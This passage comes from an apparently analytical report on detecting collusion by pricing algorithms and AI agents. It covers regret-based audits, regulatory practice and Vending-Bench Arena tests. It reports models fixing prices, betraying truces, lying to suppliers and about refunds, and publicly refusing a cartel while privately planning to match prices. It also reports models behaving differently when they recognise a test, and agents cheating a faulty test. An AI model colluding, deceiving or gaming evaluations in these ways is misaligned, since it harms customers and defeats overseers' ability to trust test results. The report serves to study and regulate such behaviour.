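An agent's memory also matters. Luo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in shorter games of 50 rounds with four possible prices. With no history and no strategic advice, the model charged the competitive price unless the game began with high prices. They gave another version a record of earlier play against tit-for-tat, a program that copies its rival's last price, and suggested that it predict its rival's strategy and adapt. This version came close to full collusion when it played against itself. With some rivals,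 it raised prices again after a long period of competitive pricing. So an agent could pass a test with an empty memory and start colluding after a few months of use.

The wording of the prompt can matter just as much, as Fish and colleagues found when they tested two versions. An authority that approved a pricing agent with one prompt would know little about how it behaves with another, and a seller can reword the prompt in seconds. A better test would use many wordings of the prompt and report the range of prices.

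Sellers may not even write the decisive sentence themselves. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model revise the instructions shared by two pricing agents, which at first contained no strategic advice. The agents competed in several simulated markets, and the model read the records and revised the instructions to make the agents more profitable, without using the instructions to pass on secret information. Tian repeated this three times.

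Prices were above the competitive level from the start, and the revisions did not significantly change total profit. But prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to what it would earn under monopoly pricing (p = 0.03 for the last round against the first). The same effect appeared in markets with different demand that had not been used in making the revisions. Among other things, the new instructions encouraged agents to keep a stable discount relative to the rival's price and to avoid ties.

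The evidence is thin because it rests largely on that one comparison. Both agents used the same instructions, so it applies best to sellers who buy from the same vendor. Still, software that rewrites its own prompt could make a test out of date without any person deciding to change anything. An investigator can read the new prompt, unlike the numbers inside a neural network, but it may not look incriminating, since ordinary sales manuals could also advise keeping a steady discount.

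### What authorities have done

Authorities have successfully inspected algorithms, mostly in cases about the conduct of a single company. In one case described by the OECD, Australia's competition and consumer authority investigated the hotel comparison site Trivago, which had advertised that it would help people find the best price. The authority used its legal powers to obtain the source code and data, and its data scientists read the code line by line. Each side hired an expert. The experts disagreed about which inputs mattered most to the algorithm, but both accepted that the most prominent offer was not the cheapest in 66 per cent of listings. Trivago had to pay 44.7 million Australian dollars.

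This was a consumer protection case, and counting listings was enough to settle the central question. No similar count would show that several sellers' programs were colluding. In the best-known British case involving pricing software, from 2016, two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other and used the software to carry out the agreement. The authority could prove the agreement without studying the algorithm closely.

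Several authorities have since hired people who could run more ambitious tests. At the end of 2019, 11 of 35 competition authorities surveyed had a data unit; by 2022, 19 of 32 did. Britain's financial regulator and Greece's competition authority also run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision. The OECD again thinks sandboxes would be more useful for detecting harm by one company than coordination between companies.

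In *AI and collusion* (March 2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reports that it is actively screening markets for algorithmic collusion and can investigate algorithmic systems, including their outcomes. This screening happens once software is in use, and the CMA leaves most testing beforehand to businesses. It says they may need to audit their data and methods. For language models, it suggests they consider stress-testing the wording of prompts and adding explicit instructions not to collude. None of these steps is a condition for using the software. A company that followed the suggestions would learn only how its own agent behaves with the rivals it chose for the test.

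### Vending-Bench Arena

The most informative public tests of collusion among AI agents come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and tries to end up with as much money as possible. Vending-Bench Arena puts several such businesses at the same location. The agents negotiate with suppliers, set prices and can email each other. Customers almost always pick the cheapest options, so the agents have a strong incentive to undercut each other.

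Andon Labs has repeated the contest as new models have come out. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, formed price cartels, as did Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and had stopped other misconduct, such as lying about refunds. In June, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the old behaviour. The latest results are in its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

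| Claude model | Results published | Rivals | Price agreements in the arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Took part, less often than earlier models |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | The only model to propose any, in five games |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Proposed or joined them in all six games |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | Rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part, in four games |

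OpenAI's models also varied. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in June, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in July. GPT-6 Sol did not collude in September, though it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers.

The models under test can't account for all of this, because their rivals changed too. Opus 5 faced a model that proposed a cartel, while neither of Opus 5.5's rivals colluded. Andon Labs made a fairer comparison in a separate internal simulation, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to coordinate, but it still tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email.

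The July games also showed how fragile the agreements were. Each of the three models paid $1.50 per bottle. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately cut its price to $2.14. By giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin, it could win nearly all the customers.

Сизов (2026) recounts in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it to the simulated management. When Opus matched the price of $2.14, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify it. Opus itself broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

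The number of cartels is a poor measure of the harm to customers. An agreement that collapses within a day costs them little. But customers gain almost nothing from a one-cent price cut unless the rivals keep undercutting each other. Two sellers who both end up at $2.14 still earn nearly the margin they had agreed on. A test should therefore track the prices customers pay over the whole year.

Testing should also look beyond explicit agreements. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, Fable 5 once openly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Anyone reading only its emails would have judged it honest. The forced undercut would be useful because it tests how an agent reacts to a price cut, regardless of what it has written to its rivals.

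### Testing groups of agents before release

The same method could work outside markets. A tester would let a group of agents settle into a shared task, then take control of one and make it act differently. If the agents are coordinating for gain, the others may punish or exclude it. To test for copying, the tester can plant a cheat, as Vaid did, and see whether other agents copy it. To test for correlated behaviour, the tester can have the agents work without any contact and check whether they still make the same choices.

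Agents are in one way easier to test than older pricing programs, because they write down much of what they are doing, whereas a Q-learning program stores only a table of numbers. After raising its drinks prices by about a third under an agreement, Opus 4.8 wrote that "the collusion held perfectly".

Choosing partners to test an agent with is at least as hard as it is for pricing software. In the June arena games, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude but never issued one, so it would have looked harmless alongside partners that never proposed a cartel. Testers can include an agent that proposes misconduct and another that breaks its promises, but they can't anticipate every model that customers will later run alongside theirs. Small simulations can also miss how far misconduct spreads. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour over several rounds, and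 testers couldn't see how far it would go in a game with three participants.

Detecting rare behaviour takes many runs. A model that joined a cartel in one game out of five would still have a 41 per cent chance of not doing so in four games, so Opus 5.5's clean record is encouraging but far from conclusive. Its thirty or so refusals are better evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that something happens in less than 1 per cent of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs with no cases. One simulated year with Opus 5.5 costs $476, so 300 would cost about $143,000, plus the cost of running its rivals. A large developer can easily afford that for one scenario, though not for every combination of partners, prompts and tasks. One run with a cartel is enough to show that an agent can collude, but a clean result is evidence only about situations like those tested.

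Some models also recognise that they are in a test, which can make them behave better or worse than they otherwise would. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", yet later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". In another case, it reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. A model that thinks nobody will get hurt may behave worse in a test than it would in a real shop.

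Andon Labs saw the opposite effect in Opus 4.8, which sometimes declined to collude because it expected the simulation to penalise it. The older Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons for declining. An agent that holds back only for fear of getting caught may collude once it thinks nobody is checking. A tester could check for this by running the same game with and without an active enforcer. The July games had no active enforcer, since management acknowledged every complaint but never intervened. It would also help to make simulations more realistic and to compare test results with records of what agents do at work.

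Finally, a test applies to one version of an agent. Luo and colleagues could not replicate the original experiments of Fish and colleagues because the old models were no longer available, and in the arena one model colluded in every game while another, a few months newer, refused. A developer can at least see when the model changes and test again. New tools, a revised prompt or a few months of accumulated notes may alter an agent's behaviour just as much, and these changes often come after the developer has handed the agent over to a customer.

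## Can collusion be detected from the prices an algorithm has charged?

A simulation test shows what a pricing program might do against rivals the tester has chosen. Once the program has set real prices for a few months, an auditor can also run an outcome audit, which is a statistical check of what it charged and how much it sold. The auditor doesn't have to examine the program's code or guess which rivals it will meet. Because the audit covers ordinary business, a seller can't do what Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, whose software kept emissions low only during tests.

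High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because an authority rarely knows what the competitive price would be. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) instead examines whether a seller could have earned more by charging a different price, given what its rivals charged. A competing seller takes such opportunities when it finds them, so a seller that repeatedly passes them up is either colluding or bad at setting prices.

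### Calibrated regret

The measure they use is calibrated regret, which computer scientists also call swap regret. The auditor takes each price the seller used and looks for a better one to put in its place, for example 1.61 wherever the seller charged 2.05 and 1.55 wherever it charged 1.80. The rivals' prices stay as they were. Calibrated regret is the average gain per round from the best set of replacements:

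R = max_σ (1/T) Σ_t [ u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t) ], where u_t(p) = (p − c) · x_t(p)

Here p_t is the price in round t, T is the number of rounds, and σ is the rule that replaces each price with another. The seller's cost per unit is c, and x_t(p) is the share of customers who would have bought from the seller at price p in round t. The rule may leave prices unchanged, so regret is never negative.

In the four-seller market used earlier, the calculation is short if all four sellers charge the same price in every round.

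| All four charge | Profit each | Best price for one seller alone | Profit at that price | Calibrated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.0815 | 1.33 | 0.0815 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 0.121 | 1.38 | 0.129 | 0.008 |
| 2.05 | 0.201 | 1.61 | 0.355 | 0.154 |
| 3.00 | 0.034 | 1.79 | 0.543 | 0.509 |

Sellers that charge the competitive price pass the audit, while those that charge the monopoly price fail by a wide margin. The regret of the monopoly-price sellers is 0.154, which is the one-round gain from undercutting and the numerator of the patience condition. The patience condition also accounts for any punishment that follows, but the audit ignores it because it holds rivals' prices fixed. A seller therefore cannot defend a high price by saying that it feared a price war.

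For the same reason, the auditor does not have to settle the dispute about Q-learning, since a price of 2.05 produces regret whether or not a threat sustains it. The audit also flags the markets in which Lee's agents got stuck at a price of 3.00, where the collusion index was negative.

It is much less sensitive to moderate overpricing. At a price of 1.50, the sellers capture about a third of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, yet each could have gained only 0.008 by changing its price. Profit changes little near the best price, so a seller can charge somewhat more than that and lose almost no profit. An audit that allowed regret of up to 0.01 would pass all four.

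If every seller's regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which each seller charges the best price it can, given what its own price reveals about the others'. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), the 2024 results imply that prices in the market model are then competitive. Prices can still be correlated in this equilibrium. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they know that demand is higher, and a sensible audit shouldn't count this against them.

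### Why one fixed price is the wrong yardstick

A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned if the seller had charged it in every round:

R_fixed = max_p (1/T) Σ_t [ u_t(p) − u_t(p_t) ]

Many ordinary learning algorithms keep this number low. Exponential weights, for example, chooses a price more often the more that price would have earned so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that with k prices and n rounds, its expected regret is at most 2√(ln k / n) times the largest possible payoff. For 15 prices and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3 per cent. The guarantee holds whatever the rivals do, but it assumes the seller can see what every price would have earned. A standard conversion turns such an algorithm into one with low calibrated regret, so sellers could meet the stricter requirement too.

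The stricter requirement matters because a seller with private information can collude and still earn more than it would by charging any single price. Hartline, Long and Zhang give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. Each customer would pay some random amount between 0 and 1 for each product, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Both sellers instead charge 0.66, except that the lower-cost seller can recognise customers who would pay no more than 0.50 for either product, and offers them 0.30.

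This seller earns about 0.178 per customer. The best single price would have earned about 0.177, so the seller's regret by the simpler measure is zero. That measure fails to detect the collusion because the discount to low-paying customers brings in enough to offset what the seller forgoes by charging everyone else the collusive price. But replacing every 0.66 with 0.60 would have added about 0.013 per customer, and calibrated regret includes this forgone gain.

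Private information is not necessary. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market with steady demand in which one seller uses a common type of learning algorithm, and its rival leads it into charging too much in a substantial share of rounds. Both earn more than they would under competition, and in hindsight neither would have earned more by sticking to a single price.

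*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that low regret against a single price is compatible with arbitrarily high prices. It is less clear how often this would happen by accident. In the paper's simulations of two standard algorithms over a million rounds, prices reliably settled at the competitive level. The algorithms may well be harmless, but an authority can't infer that from low regret against a single price.

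### What the auditor needs to know

For each round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold, and the probability with which the program chose each of its possible prices. The auditor doesn't need rivals' prices, because the seller's own sales already reflect them. Nobody has a record of how much the seller would have sold at the prices it didn't charge.

The auditor estimates this from the rounds in which the program charged those prices. Suppose it charges 1.61 in a random 5 per cent of rounds, and 59 per cent of customers buy at that price. The auditor divides 0.59 by 0.05 and enters 11.8 for those rounds and zero for all the others. The average over all rounds is then 0.59, which is the correct share. The method fails if the program never varies its price, because a year of sales at 2.05 provides no evidence about how many customers would buy at 1.61.

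The 2024 audit therefore requires the program to give every possible price some probability in every round. A seller can make any program meet this requirement by having it occasionally pick a price at random. With 15 possible prices and a probability of at least 1 per cent for each, the price is random in 15 per cent of rounds, so the original program needs about 18 per cent more rounds to get the same amount of training.

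Real sellers have good reasons not to try some prices. A shop may know some prices are hopeless, or may want to charge 2.99 and never 3.00. The 2025 version drops the requirement and makes a pessimistic assumption about prices the seller never tried. Customers don't buy more when a price rises, so at an untried price the seller could have sold at most as much as at the nearest lower price it did try. The auditor assumes it would have sold exactly that much. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought.

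Missing information therefore counts against the seller. Suppose a seller has always charged 1.33, like its three rivals, and sells to a quarter of the customers. The auditor must allow for the possibility that a quarter would also have bought at 2.05, which would have earned the seller 0.258 instead of 0.0815. Its pessimistic regret is then at least 0.177, more than the true regret of a cartel member. A few trials at 2.05 would rule this out by showing that only about 2 per cent of customers buy at that price. An honest seller still has to experiment, but it can choose which prices to test.

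Programs don't always report their probabilities, but Hartline and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate them from the prices charged over time, provided the program changes its behaviour slowly.

The amount of data is a more serious problem. Say that sellers with regret up to r should pass and those with 2r or more should fail. Both versions of the audit give the right answer with probability 1 − α if the number of rounds T satisfies

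T ≥ 2 ln(2k² / α) · (k · p_max / r)² · (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p_max the highest of them, and π the smallest probability that the program gives to any price it uses. In the four-seller market, take 15 prices up to 2.20, an error rate of 5 per cent, π at 1 per cent, and r at 0.077, half the regret of sellers who charge 2.05. The formula then asks for about 34 billion rounds. A seller that changed its price every second would need more than a thousand years. With five possible prices, each chosen at least 5 per cent of the time, the figure drops to about 124 million, or four years.

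The formula gives an amount of data that is certainly enough, and much less may do in practice. But the audit as proposed adds a safety margin, derived from the same mathematics, to the estimated regret. With a quarter of the required data, the margin alone would use up the whole allowance of 2r, so even a seller that priced perfectly would fail. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is large and consider the method better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions. Someone would have to develop a sharper test before an authority could use the method on petrol stations or flats.

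### Sellers that look as if their costs are high

The auditor also needs to know the seller's cost. If it knows only a range, the audit uses whichever cost in that range makes the seller look best, and this creates a loophole. In the four-seller market, a seller with share q is charging its best price when its margin equals 0.25 / (1 − q). At the monopoly price, which is 2.054 before rounding, each seller has 19.1 per cent of the customers. The cost that would justify the price is

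c = 2.054 − 0.25 / (1 − 0.191) ≈ 1.745

A seller whose cost is 1.00 per unit passes the test if it claims a cost of 1.745, because it would have no regret at that cost. If the authority could establish that no seller's cost exceeds 1.20, the highest price that all four could charge without apparent regret would fall to about 1.53. In this market, each cent the authority can take off the highest plausible cost lowers that price by roughly a cent.

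An audit can miss prices above the competitive level even if no seller lies about its costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20, each using a simple form of Q-learning configured with its true cost. Over a million rounds, the programs mostly ended up at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Audited at its true cost, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012. If the auditor thought the cost might be as high as 0.30, the estimate fell to about 0.003. An audit that allowed regret of up to 0.006 would therefore have failed the seller in the first case and passed it in the second.

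Hartline and colleagues accept the loophole because ordinary competition law has it too. They suggest that vendors of pricing software could log the costs their clients enter, and an authority could check prices against these logs. This would work well for a shop that resells bottled water and has invoices for it. It is harder for a hotel, where the true cost of letting a room today includes the chance that someone would have paid more for it tomorrow. The audit also assumes that costs stay constant over the period it covers.

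### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and three other computer scientists raise a different kind of objection to the audit. Their paper, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, shows that a seller with low calibrated regret can be part of a market with high prices where neither seller threatens the other or wants to change its program.

In a simple example, two sellers have no costs, customers pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. One seller, Anna, uses a learning algorithm with low calibrated regret. The other, Ben, draws a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 each round, regardless of what Anna does. If Anna charges p, she wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so her algorithm learns to charge 0.50 and earns 0.25. Ben wins when his price is below 0.50, which earns him 0.125 on average. Customers therefore pay 0.375 on average,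 whereas competition would push the price almost to zero.

Ben can do better with a more carefully chosen set of random prices, mostly high ones. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculate numerically that the average price is then about 74 per cent of the monopoly price, and that Ben and Anna split the profit almost equally. Ben's program never reacts to Anna's, so it can't be threatening her. Anna's program sets its prices to maximise her profit given Ben's prices.

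Supporters of the audit reply that it would catch Ben. In the simple case, he could have earned nearly 0.50 a round by always charging just under Anna's price, so his regret is about 0.375. He doesn't do this because her program would soon learn to cut its price too. A cartel member avoids undercutting for much the same reason, though here no one has made a threat. Hartline told Quanta Magazine that "collusion is a two-way thing", and that there must always be something a single seller can do to avoid it, which in this case only Anna has done. When both sellers have low calibrated regret, the high prices disappear.

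The reply works only if the audit is compulsory for both sellers. Aaron Roth, another of the five, doubts that the law should go after someone like Ben. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," he said, and being dumb has not historically been illegal. A small trader who picks prices by a crude rule would fail the audit without colluding. Hartline and colleagues accept this because, they argue, good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain and a business has no sound reason to use a bad one. Hartline concedes that his approach wouldn't prevent every bad outcome when algorithms compete with people, whom nobody would audit in this way.

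A milder policy would make the audit voluntary and protect sellers that pass. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, suggest such safe harbours, together with closer scrutiny of shared vendors. They prefer tests on real data to a blanket ban on implicit communication between algorithms. They prove that in some games a broad class of good learning algorithms can't avoid generating useful information about one another, so a ban could outlaw programs that compete. But a safe harbour would do little about Ben, who could choose not to apply for it.

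A pass also applies only to the recorded prices, not to the program that set them. Suppose a seller flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive program, the seller passes. Hartline and colleagues show that no test based only on observed data could fail the seller for what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. An authority that wants to know that has to go back to simulation.

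### Pricing wrappers and statistical screens

An authority could require sellers to correct prices in advance instead of checking them afterwards. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) reviews how authorities detect and prosecute collusion. Chassang and Ortner have also proposed a "pricing wrapper", a monitoring program that a seller attaches to its pricing algorithm. The seller can use any algorithm, as long as the algorithm and wrapper together have low regret.

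A wrapper could, for instance, track what other prices would have earned and override the algorithm when one of them is clearly better. Suppose all four sellers start at 2.05 and each wrapper substitutes the most profitable response to the previous round's prices. The price then falls to 1.61, 1.42 and 1.35 in successive rounds, and continues towards 1.33. Unlike the audit, this would stop the overcharging before customers had paid for it. But the wrapper still has to know the seller's cost, so an inflated cost would defeat it as easily as it would the audit. Sellers would also have to let mandatory software overrule their own.

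Authorities today use simpler statistical screens, which search market data for patterns common in cartels, such as prices that hardly move when costs do, or bids that rise and fall together. Work by Chassang, Ortner and others comes closer to measuring regret. It tests whether a company bidding for public contracts would have earned more by raising or lowering all its bids by the same percentage. This test allows for costs that differ from contract to contract, but it requires the bids of every company.

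A suspicious pattern is rarely more than a reason to investigate. In United States collusion cases, plaintiffs used to persuade a court to hear them with market data, and then obtain the internal documents that could prove an agreement. A landmark case against Nasdaq dealers in the 1990s grew out of an academic study in this way. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court decided that parallel conduct is not enough to get those documents, partly to spare companies the expense of frivolous lawsuits. Chassang and Ortner believe that screens that rarely flag innocent companies could still meet the higher standard. Screens would help least when pricing programs have colluded on their own and there is no agreement to find.

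### Auditing the actions of AI agents

Developers could keep records of AI agents' decisions in a form that auditors can use. The log would have to show which options the agent had at each decision, what it knew, what it chose, and how well the choice turned out. The agent should not be able to edit the log. The probability of the agent choosing each option is easier to estimate than it would be for a human seller. If the developer has saved the prompt and still runs the same model, an auditor can give it the same decision a hundred times and count the answers.

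The calculation requires a measurable payoff, a known set of alternatives, and many repetitions of the same kind of decision. Auctions meet all three conditions. Suppose two agents bid for advertising space that is worth 10 to each of their owners, and the highest bidder pays its bid. If both always bid 1 and share the wins equally, each earns an average of 4.50 a round. A bid of 1.01 would have won every round and earned 8.99, so each agent has regret of about 4.49 a round. The loophole from the pricing audit also exists here in reverse, since an owner could hide this regret by claiming that the space was worth only a little more than 1.

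Purchasing is a reasonable fit when the goods are standard. The payoff is the money saved, and the alternatives are the quotes the agent received. If two companies' purchasing agents had divided the suppliers between them, each would keep ignoring cheaper offers. But the auditor would learn nothing about suppliers an agent never asked, and a cheaper part may be a worse one. The small number of decisions is also a problem. An agent that places 200 orders a day makes 73,000 decisions a year, far fewer than the million rounds in the simulation with known costs.

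A company that divides computing time among its agents can also list the alternatives, which are the amounts each agent could have requested. It can measure the payoff as work finished on time, minus an internal charge for the machines. But low regret is less reassuring here, because if every agent requests more time than it needs, each may be doing the best it can for itself while the company's machines sit idle. A price audit can treat self-interest as good conduct because customers benefit when sellers undercut each other, but most workplaces have no such competitive benchmark.

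For open-ended work, the method can give exactly the wrong answer. Vaid's programming agents had to choose between honest code, which failed a faulty test, and a cheat that passed it. If the payoff is acceptance by the automatic check, the agents that cheat have no regret and the honest ones do. A better payoff would penalise cheating, but someone would have to recognise the cheating first, and the audit would then add nothing. No one could have listed the alternatives open to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, either. An auditor reading their logs would do better to look for messages between agents and for actions that their instructions forbade.

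Even in auctions, checking agents one at a time can miss collusion. If two bidders tend to bid low in the same rounds, the seller receives less, although each bidder's own record looks normal. For bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher of two independent bids averages 0.67, while two identical bids average 0.50. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, had language models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, with several differently prompted agents for each model. After they removed the effect of what all the agents could see, agents running the same model still bid slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05 on average), and agents running different models did not. Testing any single agent's bids can't detect this correlation, and a regret audit may also miss it if honest bids are noisy enough that the auditor has to tolerate some regret from everyone.

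Comparing bidders in pairs can show that they behave alike, but not why. In real auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, Xu and colleagues found that many lawful pairs of bidders were strongly correlated, often because one company was openly running several accounts. A screen strict enough to avoid flagging these pairs would also miss a good deal of collusion, and more data would not help. Xu and colleagues suggest that authorities count the independent decision-makers in a market. For AI agents, that would mean recording which model each one runs on.

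## Does requiring different algorithms prevent coordination?

If sharing a model makes sellers act alike, an authority could go beyond recording which model each seller uses and require them to use different ones. To coordinate without an agreement, sellers have to arrive at the same high price and anticipate how rivals will respond to a cut. Both are easier when all of them follow the same rule. For example, a program that matches its rivals' price rises does well against its own copy, because the copy matches its price rises too.

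Some of the older evidence supports requiring different algorithms. Q-learning programs mostly stopped colluding when researchers matched them with rivals they had not trained with, and margins at German petrol stations rose only where every local rival had adopted pricing software. But the Q-learning programs all used the same algorithm, and nobody knows whether neighbouring stations ran the same software. Researchers have only recently begun testing different language models against each other, and their results conflict.

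### Two sellers with one adviser

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two rival sellers that take pricing advice from the same language model. In each round, a seller charges a high or a low price. Its profit depends on r, a number between 1 and 2 that measures how profitable high prices are.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 2r | r |
| Seller charges low | 2 + r | 2 |

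A low price earns 2 − r more whatever the rival does, so in a single round both sellers should charge low.

In each round, the model favours high prices with probability θ and low prices otherwise, and this hidden preference applies to both sellers. Each seller receives the favoured recommendation with probability f, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. Otherwise, random error gives the seller the opposite one. Both sellers follow the recommendations they receive. The provider periodically retrains the model on the results, and θ rises if high-price recommendations earned more on average than low-price ones.

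When r = 1.5, f = 0.9 and θ = 0.5, the two sellers receive the same recommendation in 82 per cent of rounds. A seller told to charge the high price usually faces a rival that was told the same, and earns 2.73 on average. A seller told to charge the low price earns 2.27. Retraining therefore strengthens the preference for high prices, although a seller that charged high would have earned 0.50 more in that round by charging low. The high price earns more on average because the sellers share a model. With two unrelated models, a high price would have earned 2.25 and a low one 2.75, and retraining would have pushed prices down.

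High prices can last only if fidelity exceeds

f* = ½ [1 + √((2 − r) / r)]

which is about 0.79 when r is 1.5. Below that, the preference for high prices dies out wherever it starts. At a fidelity of 0.9, a model that begins with θ above about 0.08 ends up near 0.92, and both sellers then charge the high price in three quarters of rounds. Sellers raise fidelity themselves when they set a model to give the same answer every time, as most would want from pricing software. Infrequent retraining also favours high prices once θ is above the lower limit, because large batches of data average out the lucky and unlucky rounds that might have tipped the market towards competition.

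The revised version, Cao and Hu's *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), concludes that the market would move towards competition if sellers used different AI providers or ignored the AI's recommendations more often, or if random noise were added to those recommendations.

The retraining is the weak point, because the provider would have to learn how well both rivals did and train on those results without accounting for the other seller's price. This is more plausible for a vendor of specialised pricing software, which collects its clients' data for that purpose, than for the provider of a general chatbot. Cao and Hu's January version also gives three reasons to doubt that switching providers is enough: developers often train smaller models on the outputs of leading ones, the training texts of different providers overlap, and human evaluators everywhere reward similar answers.

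Correlated advice can hurt customers even without this feedback loop. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) study companies that predict what each customer will pay. They find that customers are worse off when the companies' predictions are more correlated.

### Differences in patience, data and software

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested several kinds of difference in the two-seller version of the market used earlier, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. They started from the patience condition. Both sellers have to meet it, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement. If the rival notices an undercut only with probability v, and D, M and C are again the profits from undercutting, monopoly pricing and competition, the condition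 becomes

δ ≥ (D − M) / [D − M + v(M − C)]

In this market, the required patience is about 0.4 when the rival notices every undercut, 0.56 when it notices half of them, and 0.87 when it notices one in ten.

Keppo and colleagues ran their experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of its own prices, sales and profits, and usually its rivals' prices, but never the demand formula. The prompt set each agent's patience at 0.95, or at zero for a short-sighted agent. They ran each condition 10 times. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

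| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Price | Markup over 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one without the rival's price history | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learning program, learning switched off | Never | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning program, still learning | Never | 1.58 | 8% |
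| Large model (32 billion parameters) and small model (14 billion) | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 208 | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 542 | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | Never | 1.51 | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile and that authorities could encourage competitors to use different kinds of algorithm, but the figures support a narrower conclusion.

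The pair with unequal patience is the clearest example. Its markup of 10 per cent is about halfway between the 22 per cent of two patient agents and the zero of two impatient ones. Prices fell because one agent was impatient, and they would have fallen further if both had been. The result gives no sign that the difference itself lowered prices. Keppo and colleagues didn't run a pair in which both agents lacked the rival's price history, so the experiment with unequal data allows no such comparison.

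Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program seems to give better evidence that diversity prevents coordination, but the cause is unclear. The language model kept trying to hold a steady price, while the Q-learning program jumped between prices and undercut it. This could be because the algorithms differed or because the partners were unfamiliar, since Q-learning programs also collude poorly with Q-learning programs they have not trained with. The table also understates the average price customers paid where prices never settled, because it gives the lowest price in the last round.

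The markups for three or more sellers are also too low because Keppo and colleagues measured them all against a competitive price of 1.47, although the competitive price falls as sellers enter. The demand formula gives 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Against those prices, the markups are 46 per cent, 23 per cent and at least 15 per cent. Four agents therefore kept as large a markup as two, and three agents charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. Adding sellers did slow coordination, and with four the price covered less of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but prices stayed above the competitive level even with five.

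Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with GPT-5 mini, with five runs per condition. The markup was 57 per cent for two patient agents. The markup fell only to 36 per cent when one agent was short-sighted and to 42 per cent when one lacked its rival's price history. Both mixed pairs still charged more than the monopoly price, which is the price a profit-maximising cartel would set.

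### Mixing models from different providers

A seller that switches provider usually keeps the same goal and data. Lee's experiment comes closer to this case. Lee used the cheapest models of four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), set their reasoning to the lowest level available and gave them all the same prompt. Of the 11 market compositions, four had all four sellers using the same model, six had two sellers using one model and two using another, and one had each seller using a different model. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 rounds.

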